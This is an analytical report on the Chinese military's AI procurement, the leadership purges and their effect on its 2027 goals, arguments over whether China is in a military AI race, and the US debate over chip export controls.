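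Even so, most of the targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets, and only a few concerned judging the damage after a strike. According to Erickson, the Pentagon expects the PLA to struggle to coordinate strikes and damage assessment quickly between its services. That coordination is difficult to buy from a software company because it also depends on whether the services share information and trust each other's reports.

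### Could the PLA fight with what it has?

*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, November 2026), a study for CSIS, examines the PLA's weaknesses. The title is a Chinese expression for the complacency that sets in when an army has not fought for a long time. The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so few if any of its serving commanders have led troops in one.

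Jones and colleagues interviewed military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Taiwan and elsewhere who had dealt directly with the PLA. They think the PLA has improved in almost every area, but that better equipment does not automatically increase its fighting power.

They credit the PLA with setting up permanent joint commands, which should help its services fight together. But they expect problems with joint operations in a major war, because command habits and service cultures change more slowly than formal structures. They also expect serious difficulty with "dynamic targeting", which means finding, attacking and assessing targets that nobody had planned for, such as the ship in the earlier example. Faster software would help, but the drone and the missile battery might belong to different services, which would still have to work together.

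Jones and colleagues' main concerns about personnel are command and honesty. Each unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, which could cause confusion or delay in combat. Corruption may have led to false training certificates, invented maintenance records and inflated reports of soldiers' proficiency. False records would also cause errors in the AI that the PLA uses in logistics.

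According to Erickson, the Pentagon thinks that the PLA's limited combat experience, together with a 2024 reorganization of its information and cyber forces, would also make it harder for the PLA to use cyberattacks and similar tools well.

*Peace Disease* is deliberately one-sided, because Jones and colleagues wanted to balance a literature that they think dwells on the PLA's strengths. They also say that any military, including America's, would face serious problems in a war against another major power. Their interviewees had mostly seen the PLA in peacetime encounters. The findings give good reason to doubt that the PLA could use all its equipment well, but they cannot show how it would perform against a particular enemy.

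Jones and colleagues' assessment does match the procurement notices on one point, submarine and anti-submarine warfare. They call this an "Achilles' heel" of the PLA Navy, and many of the notices were requests for help in detecting submarines and other underwater targets. The PLA seems to know about this weakness and to want AI to help fix it.

### The purges

Since 2023, Xi has removed many of the people responsible for meeting the 2027 goal. Li Shangfu, an early case, lost his posts as defence minister and member of the Central Military Commission in October 2023, and the Party expelled him in June 2024. The investigations also reached the arms industry. The authorities began investigating Tan Ruisong, the former chairman of China's main state aircraft maker, in August 2024 and arrested him in March 2025.

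In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. The defence ministry accused them of crimes involving "exceptionally large sums of money", according to the Independent. Erickson reports that He Weidong had complained in March 2024 about substandard equipment and false reports to senior leaders.

Between 2022 and February 2026, more than 100 senior officers were purged or went missing, according to CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that in August the state formally removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the Central Military Commission. Zhang had been its senior vice chairman and a close ally of Xi, and Liu had been chief of the joint staff. The Party expelled both in September for disloyalty,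 corruption and dereliction of duty, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026).

On 29 October 2026, the Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 people, including 16 military officers. It also promoted Zhang Shengmin, the general who oversees military discipline, to the Politburo. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that Zhang and Xi are now the only members of the Central Military Commission, which once had seven. In the English text of People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the Party credits its discipline campaign with removing "serious dangers" hidden in the military.

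Xi has started to fill the gaps below the commission. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, but that acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts.

### Do the purges put the goal at risk?

Specialists disagree about how far the PLA's organizational problems limit it. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026) describes a debate in which some doubt that the PLA can overcome its culture and organization at all. The Pentagon is less dismissive. It thinks the purges "very likely" cause disruption in the short term, but that the PLA could emerge more reliable. The Pentagon's best example is the missile silos that corruption had left with faulty lids. It judged in 2024 that the investigation had probably led the rocket force to repair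 them.

The PLA has kept operating. *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M'Ba and Ho, 2026) describes one of its largest exercises in the Indo-Pacific, in which the aircraft carrier *Liaoning* sailed around the Philippines. A naval task force also returned from a record 378-day deployment to the Gulf of Aden. Procurement continued too, and the PLA published its thousands of AI requests in 2023 and 2024, when investigations were already under way. The study of these requests does not compare the two years, so it cannot show whether the purges slowed their publication.

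The Pentagon does not say when the benefits of a cleaner force would arrive, and Erickson thinks some could come after 2027. The PLA could therefore be weaker in 2027 even if it becomes stronger in the long run. The Pentagon also published its judgement before Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli fell, so it could not take account of the most serious loss of senior commanders.

The damage is probably greatest in command. A newly promoted officer may need years to learn to run a joint operation, and Jones and colleagues question whether Xi is choosing replacements for their ability or their loyalty. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear also have good reason to avoid risky decisions. In procurement, investigations may stop factories from delivering faulty weapons, but they may also make honest officials afraid to approve a new system that might fail.

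The purges therefore threaten the PLA's 2027 goal of decisive victory over Taiwan more than its goal of strategic counterbalance against the United States. Counterbalance relies heavily on missiles, warheads and warning systems, which the PLA can operate under tight central control. Victory over Taiwan would require several services to work together for weeks against moving targets, with officers who could improvise when the plan failed. The PLA is probably closer to the counterbalance it wants than to being able to win a war over Taiwan.

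## Does the doctrine show that China is in a military AI race?

People use "AI race" for at least three competitions. Countries can compete to put AI into their armed forces, to secure the most computing power and the best models, or to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks. People often cite evidence about one of these competitions to support claims about another.

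The doctrine is good evidence of a Chinese effort to put AI into the armed forces. Xi called for this in the military sections of both the 2017 and the 2022 congress reports, and the 2026 five-year plan does so again. The doctrine is weaker evidence of a race for computing power and models. The PLA will need both, but the formula of integrated development does not require it to have more of either than the United States. Neither congress report mentions general intelligence in its military section.

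Also, an effort is a race only if each side hurries because of the other. A country could instead modernize its forces at a pace that suits its own budget and needs.

### Is China racing to build AGI?

The public evidence suggests that AGI is not the Chinese government's main aim. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI, not to achieve AGI. Matthew Johnson argues the opposite in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), citing national plans, local research programmes and speeches by Xi.

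Part of the dispute is about translation. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, the *PLA Daily* essay by Rong and Hu, thinks much of Johnson's evidence fits the second meaning better. That reading seems right for the industrial plans, which are mostly about using large models in factories and public services. It is less convincing for a state-backed institute in Beijing, founded in 2020 to build agents with core human cognitive abilities.

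All of this concerns civilian policy. Rong and Hu were certainly writing about human-level AI, since they used the English acronym AGI, but the translator found no visible follow-up. PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters, such as using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A secret military programme remains possible. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, found little evidence of a state-led push for AGI but acknowledged that he had no view into China's defence sector.

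Some Chinese companies want to build AGI, and DeepSeek's founder has called it the company's goal. But in January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

### The case for a race to adopt military AI

The argument that China is in a military AI race assumes that China believes AI will decide future wars, that it is building military capabilities based on that belief, and that a rival that fails to keep up will lose its advantage.

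Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, made an influential case for the first premise in 2021, arguing that the PLA wanted to overtake the US military, not just equal it, by leading a new military revolution. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then a senior science official at the Central Military Commission, had said in 2017 that intelligentization was a chance to "overtake on the curve", as a racing driver passes a rival on a bend. Kania also expected the PLA to use AI differently from the Americans because its culture, organization and military needs differed.

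Kania's analysis predates the wide use of large language models and draws heavily on speeches, books and newspaper essays. These sources are good evidence of what PLA thinkers hoped for, but much weaker evidence of what the PLA could do.

In *China's AI Arsenal*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul tried to supply the missing evidence. They drew on thousands of PLA procurement requests from the previous three years, a longer period than the 2023 and 2024 study covered, and concluded that "the PLA is delivering". They found that it was prototyping AI to pilot combat vehicles, respond to cyberattacks, track ships and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. It was also pursuing small robots that could latch onto satellites and disable them.

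Bresnick and colleagues illustrate this claim with drone swarms that can find and track targets and coordinate attacks, which they describe as still in development. Their evidence therefore better supports the claim that China is trying hard to turn belief into capability than the claim that it has succeeded.

They credit the United States with advantages in computing power, technical talent and operational experience, but expect fast Chinese experimentation to keep the gap narrow. They think technological advantages may be "hard won but ultimately short-lived". That possibility gives both sides a reason to keep spending, but it weakens the third premise, because a side that falls behind for a year may be able to catch up. Falling behind would matter most if a war started during that year.

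Adopting AI faster could also make a force worse. Bresnick and colleagues worry that the PLA might rely too heavily on AI and misread military or diplomatic signals. An enemy could encourage such mistakes by flooding social media with false information for the PLA's software to collect.

### What Chinese experts doubted

In an earlier paper, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI published from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles facing the PLA. Most of these appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, defence industry researchers wrote 16, and most of the rest came from civilian academics or gave no affiliation.

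Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. Scholars at Tsinghua University wrote that China's military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers, which Bresnick considers an overstatement. At the same time, American officials worried that China would overtake the United States. Each side may have focused on the other's successes and its own difficulties.

Many of the doubts were about data. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military records existed only on paper. Others pointed out that exercises lacked the scale and intensity of combat, so software trained on their data might fail in a war. One industry leader thought Chinese sensors were much worse than the best foreign ones. Underwater drones could barely communicate over long distances, and the PLA lacked common standards for building and testing intelligent weapons.

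The articles cannot show how well the PLA's best systems worked, because many of the writers had no access to secret programmes and those who did could not have described them. But censorship and fear of punishment probably discouraged criticism, so the writers may have had greater doubts than they published.

Since 2022, Chinese companies have released capable language models, and the PLA has begun asking for them. Such models can translate documents and summarize reports after training mostly on public text, so the PLA's lack of combat data matters less for these tasks. It still matters for recognizing a submarine's sound or an enemy radar's signal, and Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul listed missing military data as a hurdle in 2026.

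Bresnick's emphasis has changed too. A December 2024 article was titled *The Obstacles to China's AI Power*, while the March 2026 article warned that the PLA was making progress. The two views are compatible, since a military can experiment quickly and still struggle to use the results in battle. RAND's March 2026 study also found that PLA decision-makers increasingly saw problems in integrating AI.

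### Do analysts mistake slogans for plans?

Sceptics can object that much of the race argument rests on slogans and essays. An earlier CSET study warned that high-level strategies are poor indicators of how AI develops in practice, and that critics might dismiss them as "cheap talk". Bresnick noted in 2024 that the PLA had published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war and had deliberately kept its definitions vague.

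Procurement documents are good evidence against part of this objection, because before publishing a request, someone has to decide what a system should do, set a deadline and usually find funding. CSET has also studied 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from 2023 and 2024. An award is stronger evidence than a request because the PLA has chosen a supplier, but it does not prove that the supplier delivered.

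But thousands of small purchases are not necessarily part of a plan. Separate units may be buying whatever is fashionable, perhaps because their superiors expect the word "intelligent" in their reports. The documents show that the slogans affect what the PLA buys, but are less useful for judging whether its purchases will form the force the doctrine describes.

### How each side gives the other a reason to hurry

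The United States openly describes military AI as a race. In an AI strategy memo to senior Pentagon leaders and commanders on 9 January, the Department of War (2026) wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. The Pentagon is to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. One of its seven leading projects is to develop AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to kill chains.

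The memo refers to adversaries without naming China, but others make the connection. At a Chinese foreign ministry press conference in March 2026, a journalist quoted a person familiar with the Pentagon's position, who had called plans for AI tools to probe Chinese power grids and other networks "a response to what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails". *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026) records the ministry's reply that the United States was the main source of instability in cyberspace.

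China officially denies that it is racing. The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, states that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". It calls for human control of all relevant weapons systems and ultimate human responsibility for them.

According to the same passage, China is developing military AI in line with "global military revolution trends" and its own security needs. This allows China to speed up when other countries do. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military use of AI was an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). If China's government believes this, it has little reason to slow down unless other countries do too.

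The defence ministry was more pointed on 11 March 2026, after reports that the US military had used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Its spokesperson Jiang Bin warned that letting algorithms decide who lives or dies could lead to a disaster like the one in the film *The Terminator*, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. In *PLA Watch #18*, Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) call China's criticism hypocritical because the PLA is pursuing similar capabilities. They also think the operations in Iran probably made the PLA more aware of how AI could speed up its decisions.

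The US position on human control is no more precise than China's. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and neither this phrase nor China's "human control" clearly requires a person to approve each strike.

Some Chinese and American military programmes look alike. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul compare Chinese requests for large numbers of small, cheap drones with Replicator, an American plan to buy thousands of expendable drones. They also found Chinese requests that closely resembled the Pentagon's project to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across its services. The PLA also takes its terms for human control, with people in, on or out of the loop, from American debates.

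Similar programmes do not prove that one side is copying the other, because militaries with similar problems may reach similar solutions. But many of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's earlier review expected military AI to encourage arms races and pre-emptive strikes, yet still seemed to favour building it because they thought it gave the PLA its best chance of winning. If planners in both countries reason this way, they can end up in a race that neither wanted. The *PLA Daily* warning about an arms race fits this pattern, since it appeared in an essay about how to build an intelligentized force.

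### The dispute over chips

The race for computing power depends largely on American-designed chips, which Chinese companies use to train AI models. In December 2025, a month before the Pentagon memo, the Trump administration made it possible for Nvidia to get licences to sell its H200 chips to China. By April 2026 Congress was considering bills to tighten export limits.

McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published that month, argue that more access would probably strengthen the PLA. They found that it benefits in two ways, by using Chinese models that companies trained on American-designed chips and by trying to get the chips itself. Their examples include these requests:

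| Date | What a PLA unit wanted | Model or chips requested |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core hours of supercomputing | Access to Nvidia V100 or A100 chips |
| March 2025 | A training system for cyber operations, including "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek and other large models |
| May 2025 | Research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures | 16 Nvidia H100 chips, with DeepSeek and Qwen models |
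| July 2025 | A server for simulations | Nvidia H20 chips |
| August 2025 | Translation, flight path analysis and image comparison | A DeepSeek model |

Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, including export-controlled chips.

The notices show that PLA units still wanted these chips after the United States had restricted them, but not how many the PLA received or how much it depends on them. Sixteen H100s are enough to run and adapt the models in the May request, but far too few to train a leading model from scratch.

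The main argument against export limits is that the PLA can manage without American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them because of security concerns and that China does not need them to build its military. McFaul and Bresnick's own evidence partly supports this. Many of the notices require domestic technology, Beijing has told AI companies to limit their use of foreign chips, and the Chinese company Zhipu reportedly trains language models on Huawei chips. But the notices contradict the broader claim that the PLA has no interest in American chips.

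Export limits are probably better at slowing Chinese AI companies than at stopping small military purchases. A laboratory that needs sixteen chips may be able to buy them through a middleman, but a company that needs tens of thousands will find it harder to hide its purchases. The PLA can also download the models that DeepSeek and others have already published, though export limits may delay better ones.

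It is less clear how much this delay would hurt the PLA. In *Foreign Affairs*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul wrote that China was experimenting with the AI it already had instead of waiting for breakthroughs. If so, much of the PLA's progress could continue with older models and modest hardware. The limits would matter more for systems that need the best available reasoning, such as software that plans operations or looks for weaknesses in computer networks.

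The story of an AI race may have influenced American chip policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names CSET and RAND among the organizations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AI competition with China. CSET's procurement findings could still be right, but so much of the public evidence comes from this one centre that independent checks would be valuable.

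Some analysts want to adjust export controls rather than simply tighten or drop them. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026), a RAND paper, recommends a "recalibration of export controls" and more support for American open models. China opposes using export controls for economic decoupling. Its push for domestic chips makes it less likely that selling it American chips would keep it dependent on them for long.
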